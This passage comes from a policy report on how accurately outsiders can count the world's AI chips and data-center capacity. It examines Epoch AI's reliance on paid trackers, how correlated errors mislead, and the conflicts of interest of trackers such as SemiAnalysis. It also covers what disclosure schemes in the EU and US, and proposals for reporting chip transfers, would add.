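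Without the paid data, Epoch AI's estimate of Google's spending on TPUs would be less affected than its estimate of their price. It could still scale up the previous year's spending in line with Google's capital expenditure, which for 2025 gives about the same result as using analysts' estimates of Google's share. But its price model depends on reported prices for wafers and memory, and nobody could check the result without outside estimates of the finished chip's price.

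The total for Amazon's Trainium2 chips would still stand without the paid data, but the timing comes from a SemiAnalysis chart of relative production. Satellite images are a poor substitute for that chart. Epoch AI uses the chart to estimate that Amazon had received about 750,000 Trainium2s by mid-2025. Its site estimates place about the same number at Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic by then, which leaves none for anyone else. The error is more likely in the site estimates, because Amazon's chief executive put Project Rainier at only 500,000 chips in October.

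Meta and Microsoft would be the easiest owners to estimate, because their capital spending goes mostly to Nvidia-based data centers. Meta also said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, though it never confirmed that it did. If it did, it bought 12.5% of the about 2.7 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold, close to the 11% that analysts' figures imply.

Without the paid data, there is much less evidence for Google and Amazon. The Information reported in January 2025 that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, or about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue for that year. These reports make a share below 5% unlikely, although some buyers canceled or delayed orders when the racks overheated. They don't show whether Google or Amazon bought more. Even with a smaller share, Google would probably still rank as the largest owner of AI compute, since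 most of its compute is TPUs. A share of about 9% of Nvidia's sales gives Google roughly 1.1 million H100e of Nvidia chips, so halving that share would lower its total of 5 million by only about half a million.

The supply checks would lose more without the paid data. TSMC's revenue would still show how fast 3 nm sales were growing, but not how many wafers it sold. Micron's figures would still give the yearly size of the HBM market, but the quarterly pattern would become guesswork. Epoch AI says it relies "heavily" on Counterpoint's market-share data for that pattern. The packaging check would lose the most, because TSMC's packaging revenue sets only a loose upper limit. Testing whether TSMC could have packaged all the chips in the sales estimates would therefore have little value.

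Losing the paid data would affect the estimate of China's total the most. Epoch AI put Chinese companies' AI compute at about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted by Chip Briefing. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 accounts for about 710,000 of that, or 61%, and Epoch AI takes its Huawei chip counts entirely from other analysts. Customs records can't replace those counts because Huawei's finished chips don't have to cross a border.

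The permits, satellite images, customs records and indictments themselves would not change. The diversion estimate of smuggling, which uses the indictments, is already so uncertain that it could not become much less precise.

### Why agreement can mislead

Averaging several estimates reduces the error only to the extent that they are wrong in different ways. If n estimates have the same typical error σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

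σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 every estimate is wrong by the same amount. If four estimates each have a typical error of 30%, the typical error of their average is 15% at ρ = 0 and about 28% at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, adding more estimates of the same kind would not bring it below about 27%.

Correlated estimates are also closer together, which makes them look more accurate than they are. At ρ = 0.8, the four estimates would typically scatter around their own average by only about 13%. Someone who assumed they were independent would divide that by two, the square root of four, and put the average's error at about 7%, a quarter of its real size.

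Nobody has measured ρ for AI chip counts, so 0.8 is only an illustration. That value could be realistic for analysts who divide the same revenue by the same reported price and differ only in the product mix they assume.

Estimates of Huawei's 2024 production may not be independent of each other. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both estimated that Huawei made 450,000 of its 910B chips, the Chinese news outlet 36kr reported about 400,000, and the *Financial Times* gave 200,000. Epoch AI uses 400,000. Huawei publishes no production figures, so SemiAnalysis and Bernstein may well have got their identical number from the same source. If so, the *Financial Times* figure deserves more weight than it would against three independent estimates.

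A check can be circular without anyone noticing. Cambricon disclosed that one customer, probably ByteDance, supplied 79.1% of its revenue in 2024. Separate reports said ByteDance had bought about 20,000 of Cambricon's main AI chips, which is 80% of the 25,042 that Epoch AI estimates Cambricon sold. Epoch AI counts the match as additional support for its estimate. That is right if the reporters learned the number from someone at ByteDance or Cambricon, but not if an analyst got it by multiplying about 25,000 chips by 79.1%, because then the percentages had to match.

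Epoch AI writes that agreement between "independently derived" estimates increases confidence in its component figures. That is true when readers can check that the sources are independent, as with CoreWeave's filings and Nvidia's server specifications, which give nearly the same power per GPU. JP Morgan doesn't publish the method behind its packaging figures, so outsiders can't tell how independent they are of Epoch AI's. Both sets of figures could share a source for packaging yields or for Nvidia's product mix.

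Press coverage can also make one figure look like several independent ones. The *New York Times* said in July 2026 that it had relied on groups including Epoch AI, Cleanview and SemiAnalysis, according to a quotation in Chip Briefing. A later writer who cites both the *Times* and Epoch AI for the number of AI chips therefore has only one source.

### Should outsiders trust figures they can't check?

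The best argument for trusting the paid figures is that some customers can check them against their own records. SemiAnalysis says it works with hyperscalers, neoclouds, many of the largest hedge funds and government agencies. A client like Microsoft would notice if the figures about its own operations were badly wrong.

Microsoft might not say so, however. SemiAnalysis has said that hyperscalers and chip companies use its chip data for competitive analysis, so a correction from Microsoft would help its competitors. A defender of the trackers could answer that if the total is right and Microsoft's number is too high, another customer's is too low, and that customer may complain. Nvidia and its suppliers can also see whether the totals make sense. This argument is reasonable for the big American buyers but much weaker for Huawei, which is unlikely to correct an American research firm's estimate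 of its output. The free estimates also depend most on analysts when they cover Huawei.

Trackers can also talk to people whom free estimators mostly can't reach. In its job advertisements, SemiAnalysis expects senior analysts to interview executives, customers and suppliers, and to "check important claims against independent evidence". Its analysts may not always manage this, but interviews are probably the only way to learn about next year's packaging orders. There are few people to ask, because three companies make nearly all HBM and TSMC does most of the packaging, so rival trackers may be repeating the same contacts' mistakes.

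SemiAnalysis also reconciles its models with each other, which should catch contradictions but means a subscriber can't use one model to independently confirm another.

Critics of closed methods can point out that readers can't correct them. Because Epoch AI publishes its revenue figures and price ranges, anyone can replace its Blackwell price with Huang's and see how the estimate changes. Nobody outside JP Morgan can do this with the bank's packaging estimates, so Epoch AI can only guess why the bank's estimate for Broadcom is higher than its own for Google. The trackers reply that publishing their sources would end their access and give away their product, and that subscribers to some of the models can question the analysts.

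That is a reasonable argument for keeping sources secret, but not for leaving out error ranges, which wouldn't expose anyone. Epoch AI notes that outside analysts don't publish the models behind their Cambricon estimates, and it treats those estimates as single numbers with no interval. Investors may prefer one number they can put straight into a revenue forecast, but Aterio sells data center estimates with 80% intervals.

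Publishing a method doesn't guarantee that an estimate is right or that readers can check all of it. Epoch AI described the method behind its Trainium2 estimate, but the estimate was still badly wrong. Its Huawei estimate starts from a SemiAnalysis number that readers can't trace any further.

The trackers' financial interests are another reason for caution, and a dispute in June 2026 drew attention to them. SemiAnalysis sent institutional clients a pessimistic report on co-packaged optics, which puts optical links in the same package as a chip. According to TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026), the report said mass production would slip to 2028 or 2029, and shares in optics companies fell in Taiwan and the United States. At the end of June, SemiAnalysis helped launch an investment fund that holds such companies. Critics accused it of taking part in a market that it also judges.

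The timing looks bad, but it does not show that SemiAnalysis wrote the report to push prices down. A firm about to launch an optics fund also has a reason to want investors enthusiastic about optics. Kim reported in *Nvidia Executive Is Bullish on CPO Rollout, Seemingly Refuting SemiAnalysis Narrative* that an Nvidia networking executive told him roughly the opposite of what SemiAnalysis predicted. But Nvidia wants to sell the technology, so its executive is not neutral either.

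The second fund launched at the same time matters more for chip counts. It invests in memory companies (Tema ETFs, *Tema Launches Memory ETF (DISK) and Photonics & Optical ETF (LAZR)*), and SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of HBM shipments and prices that could move those companies' shares. More such conflicts are likely, because Tema ETFs (2026) said the partnership would produce funds covering the entire semiconductor value chain.

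The pessimistic Rubin note that Patel mentioned to The Information suggests he is willing to annoy Nvidia, but he published it months before the funds existed. The optics report also weakens the argument that investors wouldn't keep paying for bad data, because a report that moves share prices is worth money to the clients who read it first, even if it turns out to be wrong.

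## How accurate do the counts need to be, and what would improve them?

When the world's AI compute is growing fast, the true total soon reaches an estimate that is too high. An error in the total is therefore equivalent to a number of months:

error in months = doubling time × log₂(f),

where f is the factor by which the estimate is wrong. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If this continues, the total stock will grow at about the same rate. An error of 10% then puts an estimate about 1.2 months ahead of or behind the truth. A factor of 1.4 is worth 4.4 months, and a factor of 1.8 is worth 7.6.

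For most of Epoch AI's chip estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom, so each end is a factor of roughly 1.4 from the middle. Someone forecasting when the world will have ten times today's compute can tolerate that much error. A tenfold increase takes about 30 months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and 35 months if it grows 2.2-fold. A small error in the assumed growth rate therefore shifts the forecast about as much as a 1.4-fold error in today's total.

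An error in the counts distorts the measured growth rate only if the percentage error changes over time. Suppose an estimator counts 10% too little compute one year and 10% too much the next. True growth of 2.5-fold would look like 3.1-fold, and the doubling time would appear as seven and a half months instead of nine. An estimator who changes methods should therefore recalculate earlier years too.

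When growth is slower, the same error in a count equals more months of growth. Epoch AI expects the computing power of Huawei's yearly output to rise by 66% in 2026, a rate at which it doubles in about 16 months. At that rate, an error of a factor of 1.4 equals eight months of growth.

### When a good total is not enough

Grid planners need the right site and date for each data center. If a national forecast includes a 500 MW data center in Ohio that the developer later cancels, and misses one of the same size in Texas, the national total is still right. But the Ohio utility has prepared 500 MW it doesn't need, and the Texas utility is 500 MW short.

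Canceled projects are a problem for planners. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs for large power users and other measures to screen out speculative projects. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) covers a US Energy Department filing about PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. The department wants a way to track continuously whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or canceled. It said this could help charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them.

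Export-control officials need to know who ends up with the chips, and a world total barely helps them find out. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of what companies had sold worldwide, so an estimate of the world total that was accurate to within 5% could leave out all of it. For 2024, CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing capacity China acquired for training AI models. Smuggling would hardly weaken the export controls at the low end of that range, but it would be one of China's main sources of compute at the high end.

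### Checking an international agreement

If countries agreed to limit AI training, each would want to be confident that the others were hiding very little compute. An agreement might, for example, ban training runs that use 100,000 H100s, which is about 0.25% of the roughly 40 million H100e that companies had probably sold by September 2026. Epoch AI's list of data centers is missing about 200 times that much compute.

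Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should focus on tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because developers are getting better at training a model across several sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, too little to stand out among ordinary data centers, and 20 such sites would have 100,000 chips.

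Most data centers have no AI chips. A 2024 estimate from Goldman Sachs put AI's share of data center power at less than 20%. Inspectors who started with data centers would waste many visits, and governments would resist letting them into classified facilities. Fewer than 20 fabs make the chips, so inspectors could count the chips there.

This argument is convincing for new chips, but companies have already sold millions. Countries would first have to declare those and let inspectors count them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using security cameras afterwards to confirm that the chips stay in place. They favor monitoring both chips and data center construction, but think monitoring data centers alone may be enough when a government is checking only domestic companies.

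Inspectors would also need factory records, because outside estimates of chip production are far too rough. Making 100,000 H100e takes only about 2,000 wafers, at about 20 Blackwells per wafer. But Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output in the last quarter of 2025 differ by 15,000 wafers.

The counts need to become more accurate every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If the agreement's limit fell at the same rate while the world's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the share of compute that could safely go uncounted would shrink by a factor of more than seven each year.

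Experts disagree about how much satellite images would help. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists considers images useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity, though it accepts that they can't show the chips. Its study covered only sites of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings.

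### What would reduce the errors?

Routine disclosure of chip sales would improve estimates of the world total the most. Nvidia supplied about two thirds of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs accounted for about a fifth. If Nvidia and Google published quarterly unit counts for each model, estimators would no longer have to guess prices or the product mix for about 85% of the total. A single figure from Amazon was enough to correct Epoch AI's Trainium2 estimate.

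For their reports to be useful, the companies would have to define what counts as one chip, since Nvidia has counted each Blackwell as two GPUs. They would also have to give the date and say whether they had shipped or installed the chips. The reports would still not show who uses the chips or whether a buyer has resold them.

Paid data would mainly add breakdowns that free sources lack, such as those covering the smaller owners of Nvidia's chips and the tenants of leased data centers. It would do less to correct errors that paid and free estimates share, such as a wrong wafer price. A university or government agency could buy a subscription, though the license might limit what it could publish.

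Researchers could instead work with the data under supervision. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, has a procedure for giving outsiders access to confidential survey responses. It controls that access with data security agreements and protocols, according to an EIA notice. If SemiAnalysis offered something similar, a researcher could compare its old spreadsheets with later company disclosures and publish only the size of the errors. The firm might not like the results, but it would give away little of its product, and outsiders would have the record of accuracy they now lack.

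A funder could also pay a tracker for a license to publish aggregates, such as worldwide quarterly shipments of each chip, after a one-year delay. This would improve estimates of when chips reached buyers, which for Trainium2 currently depend on one SemiAnalysis chart. Investors might not mind the publication of old data, since they care mostly about forecasts. A fixed schedule would also stop the tracker from releasing only the figures that proved accurate. The totals would have to be broad, because if only two companies buy a chip, each can subtract its own purchases and learn what the other bought.

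More satellite images would mostly make dates more precise. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest commercial price, weekly images of one square kilometer at each of Epoch AI's 99 sites would cost about $77,000 a year. Epoch AI could then often date a new cooling unit to within a week or two instead of months. Using satellite images to search for unknown sites is much less practical, because covering the land area of the United States once would cost about $137 million. Reading more permits is a cheaper way to find these sites, at least where authorities put permits online.

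Permits would also reduce the error in estimates of a site's power more than extra images would, but neither source normally shows which chips are installed or who the tenant is.

### What Europe collects

The European Union already collects much of the information about sites that outsiders try to estimate. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. Operators must report each site's owner, location, opening month, IT power and floor area every year, and the energy used by the whole site and by its IT equipment. These figures would remove the need to estimate a European site's power from its fans. The figures would not identify the tenants of a shared building, and the regulation lets operators collect their customers' figures anonymously.

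The public gets only totals for each country and for the EU. Article 5 requires the Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual data centers confidential. The directive behind the regulation requires operators to publish information about their own sites, but it exempts trade secrets.

The confidentiality rule came from the industry. A December 2023 draft had said only that the data should be published in aggregated form, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then proposed identical wording for a new article that made all site data confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that legal experts think the clause may violate the EU's transparency rules. A successful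 legal challenge could make the site figures public without operators having to report anything new. The figures have gaps, though, because only about a third of operators had submitted complete data, according to Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*.

Some information about individual EU data centers should become public in 2027. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of a July draft, describes labels that grade each data center from A to G on PUE and water use. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027. Data centers that support defense or civil protection are exempt. The European Commission approved the scheme in September, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and Council, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*.

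A PUE grade would remove one of the smaller errors in a site estimate. A site with 100 MW of facility power has 83 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2 but 71 MW at 1.4. Outsiders would still have to estimate the 100 MW, and the grade is based on yearly rather than peak PUE.

By the end of 2028, the Commission must review the scheme and consider adding performance indicators for computing equipment and audits of the reported data. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* that the Commission also plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027, but on minimum performance standards rather than chip counts.

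### What the United States plans to collect

The United States is only starting to collect such data. In March 2026, EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center. Senator Warren's office (2026) objected that the pilots were voluntary and covered only a fraction of the country's sites. In a letter to senators, the head of EIA called the pilots a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey and said a second round would cover at least three more states.

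On November 27, EIA proposed a yearly national survey, Form EIA-872, for data centers designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that EIA expects 1,400 respondents. That is close to the 1,420 operating data center buildings on Cleanview's list, so the survey could be nearly complete. But a campus whose buildings share power and cooling can count as one facility.

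EIA would publish only aggregate data and keep each site's answers confidential. It plans to run the survey in 2027, covering 2026, and is accepting comments until January 26. The notice leaves open whether companies would have to respond. Senator Warren's office argues that a 1974 law already lets EIA require data from major energy users.

The survey would test estimates of AI compute only if EIA separated AI sites from ordinary data centers. In the pilots, EIA asked about servers and types of data center, but it has not yet listed the questions for the national form. *Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require operators to report the electricity they use to train AI models separately from the electricity they use to run them. No free source gives that split for individual sites.

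Utilities may have to report too. Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to Form 861, an existing EIA survey, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Federal regulators have also approved a plan for utilities to report users of 50 MW or more to a register, and PJM's rules include it. Under PJM's proposal, large users in 13 states could lose some of their power during shortages (Aton, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, 2026).

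A register like this is more useful for grid planning than a yearly national total, because it covers particular sites. The 50 MW threshold would leave out many smaller AI data centers. Outside estimators would benefit only if grid operators published the entries.

### Reporting chip transfers

Data center surveys don't help officials find chips that have changed owners abroad. CNAS proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, require companies to notify it of exports, re-exports and ownership transfers of controlled AI chips. CNAS thinks BIS could do this under its existing powers. BIS would then have a record of the last known owner of each reported chip, which customs records and company accounts don't provide.

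Smugglers would not report their own shipments, so CNAS also wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could make such proof a condition of an export license. If companies had reported exporting a million chips and owners could prove that 950,000 were outside China, at most 50,000 of the reported chips could have been smuggled there. Some of those might only be broken or switched off. Officials would then have an upper limit based on records instead of a guess about how much smuggling is detected. The limit would not cover unreported chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

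The notifications would go to BIS, not to the public. US law generally keeps information about export licenses confidential, so BIS would probably publish totals at most. The table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | Status | What the public would get | What would stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center database | In force | National and EU totals | Figures for each site |
| EU labels | Due in 2027 | Each site's efficiency grades | The site's power and energy use |
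| US Form EIA-872 | Proposed | National statistics | Each site's answers |
| PJM register of large users | Approved | Not settled | Not settled |
| Notification of chip transfers | Suggested by CNAS | Perhaps totals | Owners and shipments |

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies mainly object that disclosure would reveal business secrets. Microsoft told reporters that it supports more openness "while protecting confidential business information", according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. A competitor who knew the exact power and opening date of each site could guess when a company would be able to train a larger model. Anyone could also divide revenue by unit counts to get average prices, which customers could use when negotiating.

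But competitors can already buy estimates of much of this data. SemiAnalysis sells hyperscalers site-by-site estimates of their rivals' capacity. Secrecy therefore keeps the data from the public more than from competitors, although paid estimates are less exact than a company's own figures. Nvidia's chief executive has also already given both the revenue and the number of chips for Hopper, which is enough to work out a rough average price. Publishing a year late would protect current plans and negotiations, and would still be soon enough to test the estimates.

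Confidentiality might also encourage companies to answer surveys fully, but most operators in Europe failed to submit complete data even though the Commission had to keep it secret.

Security is a better reason to withhold some details. A complete public list of AI data centers could help thieves or saboteurs choose targets. The largest sites are already on Epoch AI's free list, so publishing their power would add little risk, but publishing details of small or classified sites could add more. The EU exempts defense sites from its labels, which is sensible for a public efficiency grade. But an arms-control agreement with the same exemption could leave out the very chips that other countries worry about. Inspectors would have to report on those chips privately, and a government might refuse to let them in.

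Answering EIA's survey would cost companies little. EIA estimates that all the responses would take 12,200 hours and cost $1.16 million a year, or about nine hours and $830 per respondent. By comparison, a 1 MW hall full of H100s holds about $17.5 million of chips at $25,000 each.

Governments would have to spend more. CNAS supported a White House request to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026, partly to modernize its tools. It expects enforcement to pay for itself through fines. It also estimates that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made $140 million, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls.
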